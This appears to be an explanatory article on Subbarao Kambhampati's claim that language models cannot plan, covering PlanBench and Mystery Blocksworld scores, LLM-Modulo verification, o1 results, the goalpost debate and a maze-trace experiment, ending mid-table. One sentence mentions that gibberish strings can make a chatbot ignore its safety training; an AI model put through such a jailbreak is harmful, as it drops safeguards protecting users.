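# Criticisms of Subbarao Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan, and how the claim has aged

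## What Kambhampati claimed and how he tested it, 2022 to mid-2024

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University who has worked since the 1980s on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2016 to 2018. Since 2022 he has argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not plan. In his view they produce text that resembles the plans in their training data but does not hold up when someone checks the details. Critics answer that his tests are unfair to language models, that newer models pass them, and that he changed the standard when they began to pass.

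### A planning problem with three blocks

The dispute is about "planning" in a narrow, technical sense. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the domain Kambhampati's group has used most, blocks stand on a table or on one another and a single hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from another block.

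Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation in which every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table and clear, meaning that nothing sits on it. After the action, the hand holds the block and those three facts are false.

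Suppose that block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, written in PDDL as `(on a b) (on b c)`. A correct plan has to interleave the two halves of the goal. Moving C to the table and then putting A on B achieves the first half, but A has to come off again before B can go onto C. Putting B on C straight away achieves the second half but buries A under both blocks.

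| Step | Action | What must hold first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table, hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
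| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, goal reached |

Planning researchers know this puzzle as the Sussman anomaly. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, the slides for an April 2024 talk, Kambhampati (2024) used it as an early example of a problem on which language models failed.

A verifier is a program that checks a proposed plan. It goes through the actions in order, confirms that each action's preconditions are met, updates the state, and compares the final state with the goal. A plan that opens by picking up A fails because C is on top of it. If a plan makes only legal moves but ends after putting A on B, it still fails, because B is not on C. Kambhampati's group uses a verifier called VAL, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

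That strictness is central to his case. In a September 12, 2023 column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he divided planning into knowing the actions and the usual recipes, and assembling that knowledge into a sequence in which no step spoils another. He granted that language models are good at the first part, but argued that many papers reporting planning ability test little else. For example, a "wedding plan" that nobody will execute line by line can hardly fail. In other papers, a person keeps prompting the model until the plan is right, which he compared to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

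### PlanBench and the scores of plain language models

Kambhampati's group began testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022 and turned the tests into a public benchmark. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) has eight tasks. Two test planning itself, by asking for a valid plan or an optimal one. The other six are easier related tasks, such as judging whether a given plan works, predicting the state after a series of actions, reusing part of an earlier plan, and replanning after an unexpected change. Including the renamed versions described below, the benchmark has about 26,250 prompts.

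For each problem, a generator writes a random instance in PDDL and a template turns it into English. The model receives the rules and the problem, plus one solved example in the "one-shot" condition but not in the "zero-shot" condition. A parser converts the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checks the resulting plan. If the parser cannot find a plan in the answer, the answer counts as wrong.

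Most of the scores in the dispute come from one part of the benchmark, a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The group ran nearly every new model on this set, so scores from different years are comparable, but a fixed public set can also leak into training data. For that reason, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) treats results on it as an upper bound on ability. The paper, which appeared in September 2024, mainly reports on OpenAI's then-new reasoning model o1, but it also collects the scores of plain language models, those not trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 600. The GPT-3 row comes from the group's 2023 study, described below.

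| Model | Blocksworld, one-shot | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Mystery Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery Blocksworld, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | not tested | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems, and the best plain model of 2024, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a search program that returns only valid plans), solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second on each. People also did better than GPT-4. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave 50 participants one problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

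Kambhampati often cites a lower figure from the same 2023 study, a success rate of about 12% for GPT-4. This average includes the renamed problems and Logistics, a domain of trucks and aeroplanes in which GPT-4 solved 14% of problems with an example and 7.5% without. Using English did not hold the models back, since GPT-4 did far worse on the Blocksworld problems in PDDL, solving 106 at best.

GPT-4's result on one of the easier PlanBench tasks is perhaps more telling than the headline scores. The task gives the model a starting state and a legal series of actions and asks for the resulting state, which requires no search, only applying the stated rules in order. GPT-4 answered correctly in only 31.8% of cases.

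### Renaming the blocks

By 2023 the scores were rising, and Kambhampati wanted to know whether GPT-4 had begun to plan or had merely absorbed more examples. He tested this with obfuscation, which changes the names in a problem but keeps its logic the same. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block is a "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". The six-step plan above would read: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A second version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits. Drew McDermott had introduced obfuscation to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains.

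A classical planner handles the renamed problems exactly as it handles the originals. Without an example, GPT-4 fell from 210 problems solved to 1 in the Mystery version and none with random strings. No model in the table reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 did somewhat better in two variations. It solved 54 problems, or 9%, when the researchers showed it a worked example that tracked the state after every action, and 10% when the prompt included a full dictionary from the Mystery terms back to the ordinary ones. The dictionary result is the harder one for a defender of GPT-4 to explain, because language models translate well, and a model that could both translate and plan should have recovered most of its ordinary score.

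Kambhampati argues that a system working from the rules it has been given would perform equally well if the things in those rules were renamed. GPT-4's score depended heavily on the names, so he concludes that it was drawing on what it had read about blocks and stacking, which he calls "approximate retrieval". *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati 2024), a revised version of the column, contrasts this with a database, which looks up a stored record exactly. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it can mix remembered patterns into something new and cannot guarantee even a faithful copy of what it has seen. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, while a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

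The results show that much of GPT-4's performance depended on familiar names. It is less clear that they rule out reasoning, since a system might reason but do it worse with misleading vocabulary, and critics have disputed the test's fairness on those grounds. Kambhampati reported in talk slides that five people, offered a $15 bonus for success, each solved a Mystery problem, but five people are too few to settle much.

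Kambhampati also made a theoretical argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a position paper first posted in February 2024 (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). He and his coauthors point out that a language model takes the same time to produce each next word however hard the question is. It gives a yes or no answer to a logical problem that no program can be sure of settling as fast as it does to a trivial one. They conclude that such a system cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. The argument works well against a model that answers at once, but is weaker against one that writes at length first and so spends more computation on harder problems. The paper sets that case aside in a footnote as a change to the prompt or the training.

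The renaming results arrived in the spring of 2023, when Microsoft researchers had just described "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and public worry about existential risk was high. In the column, Kambhampati joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, one could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. He labelled the line tongue-in-cheek, and the revised version moves it to a footnote. The joke still has a serious side, because many accounts of dangerous AI assume a system that can carry out long plans against opposition. The position paper uses the same results to raise a different concern, that people were rushing to build agents (programs that let a language model take actions) and that acting without being able to plan is itself a hazard.

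Ten days after the column, Kambhampati posted that his students had tried a new version of GPT-3.5 that was drawing attention for its chess. The blog post *better at chess still sucks at planning* (2023) records that they found no improvement in planning.

### Two attempted remedies, and the one he recommends

Training or self-correction might help a model that cannot plan unaided. In the 2023 study, the researchers tried training first. They trained GPT-3 further (fine-tuned it) on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, which raised its score from 6 to 122 of the 600 test problems, about 20%. They called the effect limited, though the gain was large in relative terms. Kambhampati's main objection did not depend on the score. In the column, he allows that more data might raise it further but argues that this would still be retrieval. In his slides, he mocks the idea of having a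 classical planner solve a trillion Blocksworld problems, training a model on the answers, and then asking the model to guess what the planner could have worked out.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them and trying again, for up to 15 rounds, on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. In almost every domain the final answers were worse than GPT-4's first attempts, mainly because it often rejected a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Performance rose substantially when an external verifier replaced GPT-4 as the critic.

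That contrast is the basis of LLM-Modulo, the design Kambhampati proposes instead. The language model proposes a plan, and external verifiers check it. If they find a fault, they send back feedback ranging from "try again" to a list of every error. The model then proposes another plan, and the loop repeats until the verifiers accept one or the rounds run out. An accepted plan is correct by the verifiers' rules, but the loop produces one only if the model guesses well enough.

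With GPT-4 proposing plans, VAL checking them and a limit of 15 rounds, the reported success rates were 82% in Blocksworld, 70% in Logistics and 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. According to the 2023 study, the researchers ran the loop on 50 problems per domain that GPT-4 had already failed, so the Blocksworld figure means that the loop solved 41 of those 50. The position paper's statement that performance "improves to 82%" is easy to misread as an overall score. If those failures were typical, the loop would raise GPT-4's overall Blocksworld score from 34% to roughly 88%.

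Stechly and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 no feedback, repeating the original question until the verifier accepted an answer, and this kept most of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reliably filtering repeated guesses, and it is unclear how much the model learns from the criticism. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that classical planners are far more efficient on the problems they can solve. They expect LLM-Modulo to be useful on problems that are hard to state in PDDL. They report a sixfold improvement on a travel-planning benchmark where the best existing methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time.

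### The claims, as he stated them

The column of September 2023 and the position paper of February 2024 contain five claims that later results can support or weaken. Kambhampati's wording became stronger between the two, from having seen no "compelling reason to believe" that language models plan to stating that they cannot.

1. **Language models do not plan on their own.** The column reports no sign that GPT-4 can generate executable plans autonomously (2023). The paper holds that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification" (2024).
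2. **Their successes are approximate retrieval, and fail under obfuscation.** What the models do is "a form of universal approximate retrieval" (2023), and the drop under renaming "further suggests" as much (2024).
3. **Fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval.** Better scores after such training do not "prove that LLMs are able to plan" (2023). A higher score on similar problems therefore cannot refute this claim, though success on problems unlike the training set would count against it.
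4. **Models cannot reliably check their own plans.** The column sees "no basis" for assuming that they can correct themselves as people sometimes do (2023). The paper says that they "cannot verify plans and thus cannot improve by self-critiquing" (2024).
5. **They are useful when paired with external verifiers.** Their ideas "can still be valuable" in LLM-Modulo arrangements (2023), which the paper develops into a general design whose plans carry the verifiers' guarantee of correctness (2024).

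## The objection that renamed problems are unfair to language models

Much of Kambhampati's argument that language models retrieve plans rather than work them out depends on a sharp drop in their scores when his group renamed the terms in block-stacking problems. Critics answer that the renamed problems are worded so oddly that a model may misunderstand them before it starts planning.

### One problem in three wordings

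In their September 2024 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues printed the same four-block problem in each wording. A blue block sits on an orange one, a red and a yellow block stand on the table, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The solution doesn't use the red and yellow blocks. Blue is object b and orange is object c in the Mystery version, and they are objects 1 and 2 in the random version.

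| Part of the problem | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | b craves c | `b6e9q4r60gagvdcn` 1 2 |
| Start | Blue is clear | province b | `tv30k33pzoulq16w` 1 |
| Start | Orange is on the table | planet c | `af9tse23ljclsqad` 2 |
| Start | The hand is empty | harmony | `cql4o62p1yeke3ok` |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | c craves b | `b6e9q4r60gagvdcn` 2 1 |
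| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | feast b from c | `wio5amhq7814n006` 1 2 |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | succumb b | `kip9uw781pv62umn` 1 |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | attack c | `u64y1a9apusmslxb` 2 |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | overcome c from b | `j4gv801gnu2it0yj` 2 1 |

The logic is the same in every column, but the English prompts differ in more than vocabulary. The plain prompt states the rules in ordinary sentences, for instance that one can pick up a block only with an empty hand. The Mystery prompt instead lists facts, so before an attack, "the following facts need to be true: Province object, Planet object, Harmony". It also uses "from" for both feasting and overcoming, although feasting takes a block off another and overcoming puts one on another, so a solver has to work out the direction from the listed effects.

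### The objection on LessWrong

The complaint appeared in June 2024 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2024) asked whether language models can reason in general, and what the answer implies for how soon dangerous AI might arrive. eggsyntax took Kambhampati's results seriously, listing Blocksworld first among the three pieces of evidence against general reasoning that the writer found most compelling.

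In a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax objects that the renaming made the task needlessly hard by "pushing against the grain of the English language", which is what language models have learned best. For example, it used "pain object" as a statement of fact and let one object "feast" another. Eggsyntax thought people would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible too, and wanted the experiment repeated with a renaming that respects English grammar. This could use invented words, as in "blick the red wug off the blue wug".

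One commenter was tempted to run the repeat, and found it plausible that models would do much better but also that they would not. Another had some sympathy for the idea of approximate retrieval but thought Blocksworld gave only limited evidence for it.

The Mystery vocabulary kept one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from answering the problems at all, for a reason unrelated to planning. Its safety filter rated them a medium risk of dangerous content, so Valmeekam and colleagues left its Mystery scores blank.

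In one Mystery problem from PlanBench, a craves b, d craves c, and the goal is for c to crave a. In ordinary terms, D sits on C, and C has to go onto A. Valmeekam and colleagues give the correct plan as feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, and overcome c from a. After seeing one solved example, GPT-4 proposed to feast a from b, succumb a, attack d, overcome d from a, and feast c from a. The third step, attack d, is illegal because d is not on the table.

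Both sides could cite this answer as evidence. Its first four verbs follow the same order as the solved example, which looks like copying. The last step looks more like a misreading. In ordinary English, something that craves a thing might feast on it, but under the problem's rules, feasting ends the craving. That explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with GPT-4 ending on the same step when it had no example to copy.

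A third attempt at the problem is harder to blame on vocabulary. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write out the state before each action. It copied the starting facts correctly, then chose to attack d because, it said, "planet d" was true, although that fact was not in the list it had just written.

### How people cope with renaming

If renaming makes problems harder for everyone, we learn less about a model from a fall in its score. Giving people the same problems would test this, but Kambhampati's group tested people only on the plain wording. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave their 50 participants a worked example and the same rules the models received. Of the 39 who found a valid plan, 35 found a shortest one, although nobody had asked them to.

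These people could use pen and paper, while the usual prompt without an example included an instruction to give only the actions. The difference probably mattered little for GPT-4, which solved 214 of the plain problems when the researchers had it write out every state and 206 when they gave it an ordinary example.

The study tested nobody on the renamed versions. The closest thing to a human baseline is the five people in Kambhampati's slides who each solved a Mystery problem. Their success suggests that the Mystery wording is readable with effort, but it is not evidence about the random strings.

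A different kind of puzzle provides better evidence on people. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They swapped the letters of each language while keeping its patterns intact, so that prior exposure to the language would no longer help a model. Then they randomly assigned 172 people to an original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems.

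Participants averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. The 5.7-point drop is barely statistically significant on one test (p = 0.041) and not significant on another (p = 0.059). Participants found even the originals very hard, and random guessing would have scored about 9%. Two Olympiad medallists checked the disguised problems and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them. Khouja and colleagues suspect that participants tried less hard when the text looked strange, since they spent somewhat less time on it.

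How models compare with people depends on which of the paper's figures one uses. In the main text, the average model's score falls from 45% to 37% on these six problems, and reasoning models lose 5.8 points, about as much as people. In the appendix, the average model's score falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, roughly twice the human loss. Both sets of figures suggest that some loss is normal even when the logic has not changed, and Khouja and colleagues warn against attributing all of a model's drop to lost knowledge.

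This supports the critics up to a point, but GPT-4 lost nearly all of its score on Mystery Blocksworld when it was given no example. Khouja's linguistics participants kept about three quarters of their average score, or a little over half of it after subtracting what guessing would earn. The comparison is loose because those participants still read their instructions in normal English, whereas the Mystery prompt disguises the rules themselves.

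### Three replies from Kambhampati's group

The group's papers contain three answers to the objection, although the first two predate the LessWrong post and none is addressed to it.

The first is that names make no difference to a classical planner, so renaming cannot have removed information or made the search harder. This does not answer the complaint that renamed problems are harder for a language model to read, because a classical planner does not process English.

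The second reply, the PDDL test, bears more directly on the complaint. PDDL has no English grammar to break, and the renamed file differs from the original only in its names. GPT-4 still did much worse with the Mystery names:

| GPT-4, problems solved out of 600 | Plain names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 |
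| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 |

Awkward grammar therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop. Misleading meanings still could be, since "attack" and "feast" remain in the PDDL version. The random strings remove those meanings, and GPT-4 did no better with them in English, solving 12 problems with an example and none without one. But the strings are unwieldy, and a model has to copy them exactly. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tried to combine the two fixes by using random names and what they describe as unambiguous PDDL. They contrast the new results with "flat zeroes" from earlier models. But the solvable example in their appendix is in English, so it is not entirely clear which format those scores came from.

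Repeating the test as eggsyntax asked, with neutral words in normal English sentences, would still be informative. Given these numbers, though, it would be surprising if normal grammar alone brought GPT-4 back to solving 200 problems.

The third reply is a test in which the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary. In a page added after the Mystery rules, they told it to think of the objects as alphabet blocks that one hand stacks on a table, and they translated all five kinds of fact and all four actions. "Harmony", for example, meant an empty hand. They invited GPT-4 to work in ordinary terms and translate its answer back at the end. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems.

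This result rules out the explanation that GPT-4 failed only because it could not know what the words meant. It is still compatible with some planning ability, because GPT-4 had to translate the problem, plan, and translate back, and an error at any stage spoils the plan. But for mistranslation to lower its score from 35% to 10% on eight-step plans, which are about the middle of the range, GPT-4 would have to get roughly one action in seven wrong. That is a high error rate with only four verbs to translate. Valmeekam and colleagues' conclusion about "composing reasoning operations" fits best. GPT-4 could do each part to some degree but could not reliably combine them.

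### The New York Times puzzle

The argument about wording also applies to problems that nobody has renamed. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, Kambhampati gave The New York Times this puzzle as an example of what current models got wrong: Block C is on block A, and block B is separately on the table. How can one stack A on B and B on C without moving C?

The goal cannot be reached without moving C. If C stays on A, putting A on B and B on C would require each block to rest on another in a circle. Nobody can lift A out while C is on top of it.

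Without the ban on moving C, this problem would be the Sussman anomaly, whose six-step textbook solution begins by unstacking C from A. A model that repeats that solution would break the ban on its first step.

The commenter found the original sentence needlessly hard to parse and split it into shorter ones. Claude 3 Opus then handled the reworded version without trouble, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed less reliable. Another participant replied that Claude 3 Opus "did fine" even with the original wording, and posted its answer.

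Claude correctly said that the stack is impossible but gave the wrong reason. It wrote that getting B on top of C would require moving C "to place block B underneath it". But C has nothing on it, so B can go there immediately. A is the block that cannot get where it needs to go, and Claude never mentioned that A is stuck under C.

Critics see the episode as evidence that such examples are fragile, because a failure that Kambhampati reportedly offered to a newspaper disappeared when other people tried another model or tidied up the sentence. For Kambhampati, Claude's answer is close to a perfect example of what he describes, a fluent and confident explanation whose details prove wrong when someone checks them. The puzzle is also a weak test, because the right verdict is "no" and a model can reach it without understanding the problem. A solvable puzzle would have required Claude to produce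 a plan that a verifier could check. One answer from one model settles very little, but "did fine" overstates how well Claude did.

### What renaming measures

A drop in scores under renaming measures how much a model relies on familiar words. Those words can help it recall plans about blocks, which is Kambhampati's explanation, but they can also make the rules easier to follow. Anyone who knows what a stack is, for example, doesn't have to work out from a list of facts that the bottom block is stuck. The Mystery scores alone aren't enough to tell these two effects apart. A system that needs the second kind of help may still be planning, since people often need it too when they plan.

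Relying on familiar words is still a real limitation. Planning from stated rules is most useful when the rules are new, and new rules often come with unfamiliar names, such as the part numbers in a warehouse or the commands in a company's own software. If a model can plan only in familiar vocabulary, its plain-English score overstates its planning ability.

The fairness objection also doesn't apply to the plain-English results. GPT-4 did much worse than people on the ordinary problems, where every block and action had its usual name, and it usually failed to predict the outcome of a series of legal moves. Those results are better evidence that GPT-4 planned badly than its results on Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 52.8% of the same Mystery problems in September 2024, so the strange wording was not beyond every language model.

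## The o1 results of September 2024 and the charge of moved goalposts

In mid-September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the first of what are now called reasoning models. OpenAI had trained them to write a long intermediate text before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had run both models on PlanBench. The table shows o1-preview's results without a worked example.

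| Test | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 587 of 600 (97.8%) | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 317 of 600 (52.8%) | 83 seconds |
| Blocksworld with random strings | 224 of 600 (37.3%) | 111 seconds |
| Larger Blocksworld problems | 26 of 110 (23.6%) | not reported |

No plain language model had solved more than 376 of the ordinary problems or 26 of the Mystery ones. In case the Mystery vocabulary had leaked into OpenAI's training data, the researchers used new random strings as names for this test, so o1-preview could not have memorized the renamed versions of the 224 problems it solved.

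OpenAI's o1-mini solved 340 of the ordinary problems, fewer than the plain model LLaMA 3.1 405B, but it solved 115 of the Mystery problems, compared with LLaMA's 5. Greater familiarity with stories about blocks would have produced the opposite pattern. The new training seems to have helped most where a model had to work from the stated rules.

### Where o1-preview failed

The 110 larger problems have up to 20 blocks and need 20 to 40 steps. Most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of the model's thinking, which may have lowered its accuracy.

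One of the longer answers they printed was nearly correct. Six blocks stand in a single tower, from the top D, B, F, E, C, A, and the goal is a tower reading D, B, C, A, F, E. The shortest solution takes 20 actions, and o1-preview proposed 22. It put D on the table, lifted B, and then stacked B on C, which is illegal because F and E were still on top of C. If it had put B on the table instead and left out the next two actions, its answer would have been a correct shortest plan. A verifier gives this answer the same score as gibberish, which is right for a plan someone has to execute but hides how close the model came.

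The researchers also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal, such as C being on D and D on C. o1-preview recognized 27% of them as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan without explanation in 19% of cases and a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, in the other 54%. Earlier models had generally recognized none. With random strings, o1-preview recognized only 16%, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. It sometimes justified a wrong answer by misapplying the rules, in one case counting A as "on" C because A was on B and B was on C.

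Running o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classical planner Fast Downward took a quarter of a second per problem and cost almost nothing.

Other tests that autumn had similar results. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang et al., 2024) found that o1-preview outperformed GPT-4 but often included redundant actions and generalized poorly on spatially complex tasks. In October, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly et al., 2024) reported that connecting o1-preview to an external verifier that caught its mistakes raised its score on the larger Blocksworld problems from about 24% to 98.2%.

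### The charge, and how much the old results had mattered

The September paper's title, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeats the claim that LLMs can't plan and puts o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model" or LRM. Valmeekam and colleagues described ordinary LLMs as approximate retrievers and o1 as apparently trained to be "an approximate reasoner". They argued that tests of LRMs must also consider "efficiency, cost, and guarantees".

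The LessWrong writer eggsyntax had earlier treated Kambhampati's results as strong evidence against general reasoning in language models. In a footnote to the follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax expressed exasperation at "the level of goalpost-moving in this new paper" but did not say which goalposts had moved.

In the same post, eggsyntax revised five probability estimates. Four were about ARC, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles with a grand prize for scoring 85%.

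| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Language models alone reach the ARC prize mark before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches it with simple tools | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that reaches it with simple tools | 75% | 90%, with a question mark |
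| The current architecture, with tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

Kambhampati's benchmark was one of several reasons for these changes. Scores on ARC had also risen, and a commenter had found many errors in a planning and scheduling paper that eggsyntax had relied on in June. But eggsyntax thought the jump on Mystery Blocksworld should change people's minds most, and concluded that language models could probably scale "straight to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without a further breakthrough. A commenter objected that success on toy problems did not justify such a large conclusion. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the earlier failures, which had helped persuade a careful reader that dangerous AI might be further off.

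### Which standards were new

The demand for guarantees was not new. Kambhampati's group had checked plans with an external verifier from the start, and his 2023 column already recommended pairing language models with one. But a guarantee is a poor test of whether something can plan, because people offer no guarantees either. In the group's own study, 22% of participants failed a plain Blocksworld problem. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to let o1 run a chemical plant unsupervised, but it doesn't settle whether o1 can plan.

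It was also fair to test o1 on larger problems. The group had designed PlanBench to be extended, and in May 2024, before o1 existed, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had reported that prompting plain models to reason step by step did not reliably help them with larger problems. With the unsolvable problems, the researchers were checking a claim that OpenAI's Noam Brown had made at the launch, that o1 could now recognize such problems.

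Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that cost and speed were new criteria. They explain that a plain model's running time depends only on the length of its output, whereas o1's varies unpredictably from problem to problem. That is a sensible reason to start measuring cost, but a high price doesn't show whether the model plans. The comparison with Fast Downward doesn't show this either, since a person with pencil and paper would also lose to it.

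It is harder to judge whether putting o1 in a new category moved the goalposts. OpenAI itself had presented o1 as a fresh start, "resetting the counter back to 1", so Kambhampati's group did not invent the distinction to save their thesis. They guessed that o1 combined a language model with a system for choosing among chains of reasoning, much as AlphaGo chose among Go moves, and they called it "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. Kambhampati has since dropped that view. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic".

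If he is right about that, he cannot use the category to defend his position paper's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves, because a language model with additional training solved 97.8% of his ordinary problems without a verifier. The claim then holds only for models without such training, which makes it much narrower than many readers took it to be. This is the strongest version of the goalpost charge. The September paper did not hide the result, however. It described a "quantum improvement", acknowledged that o1 nearly saturated the original small problems, and phrased the second half of its title as a question. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model o1* (2025), dropped the slogan from its title.

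In 2023 he had already argued that better scores after fine-tuning would not prove that a model plans. He therefore did not invent the objection once models began to pass, but it makes his position difficult to refute, since language models acquire all their abilities through training. The renaming test had offered a way around this difficulty, because success under unfamiliar names was supposed to show that a model worked from the rules. o1-preview partly passed it, so in 2024 his group began to write of approximate reasoning instead of retrieval. In the 2026 interview he again described reasoning models as performing "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He has not said which test, or what score on it, would change his mind.

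### His explanation of the higher scores

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, attribute much of the improvement to verifiers. Their main example is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose developers published their method. During training, the model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with intermediate text and an answer. A program, the verifier, checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, whatever their intermediate text contained.

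In his LLM-Modulo design, a verifier rejects bad plans while the system is running. In reasoning models, the verifier is used earlier, during training, which compiles its judgements into the model. On this view, the success of reasoning models partly vindicates him, because external checking supplied what plain models lacked. This describes the training fairly, but people also learn from external checking when teachers mark only their final answers, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason.

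The other half of his account concerns the intermediate text, usually called a thinking trace, which Kambhampati calls "mumblings". R1's developers had celebrated an "aha moment", in which the model wrote "aha" and seemed to have had an insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the word does not reflect a hidden change of mind, because the only difference at the next step is one more word in the model's input.

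They offer a hypothesis about why traces help anyway. For a task T there may be some extra text PA (for "prompt augmentation") that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

Training would then teach the model to produce a useful PA for each task. The formula doesn't require the PA to make sense to a reader. Text that is meaningless to people can still steer a model. For example, strings of gibberish can get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The authors call the idea speculative.

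### The swapped-trace experiment

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to make sense to be useful. They used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. Every operation goes into a log that a program can check line by line, which nobody can do with R1's pages of English.

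The researchers trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes each. Some models learned from the maze and the correct path alone. Others also saw the A\* log for that maze, which served as the thinking trace. A third group saw the log of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in question. The appendix adds a smaller study of Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from general text, which the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes. These are the percentages of test mazes solved:

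| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, loop-free mazes | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small, loop-free mazes | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small, loop-free mazes | Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Small, randomly placed walls | Same kind | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free mazes | Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
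| Qwen3-8B, loop-free mazes | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free mazes | Caves with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

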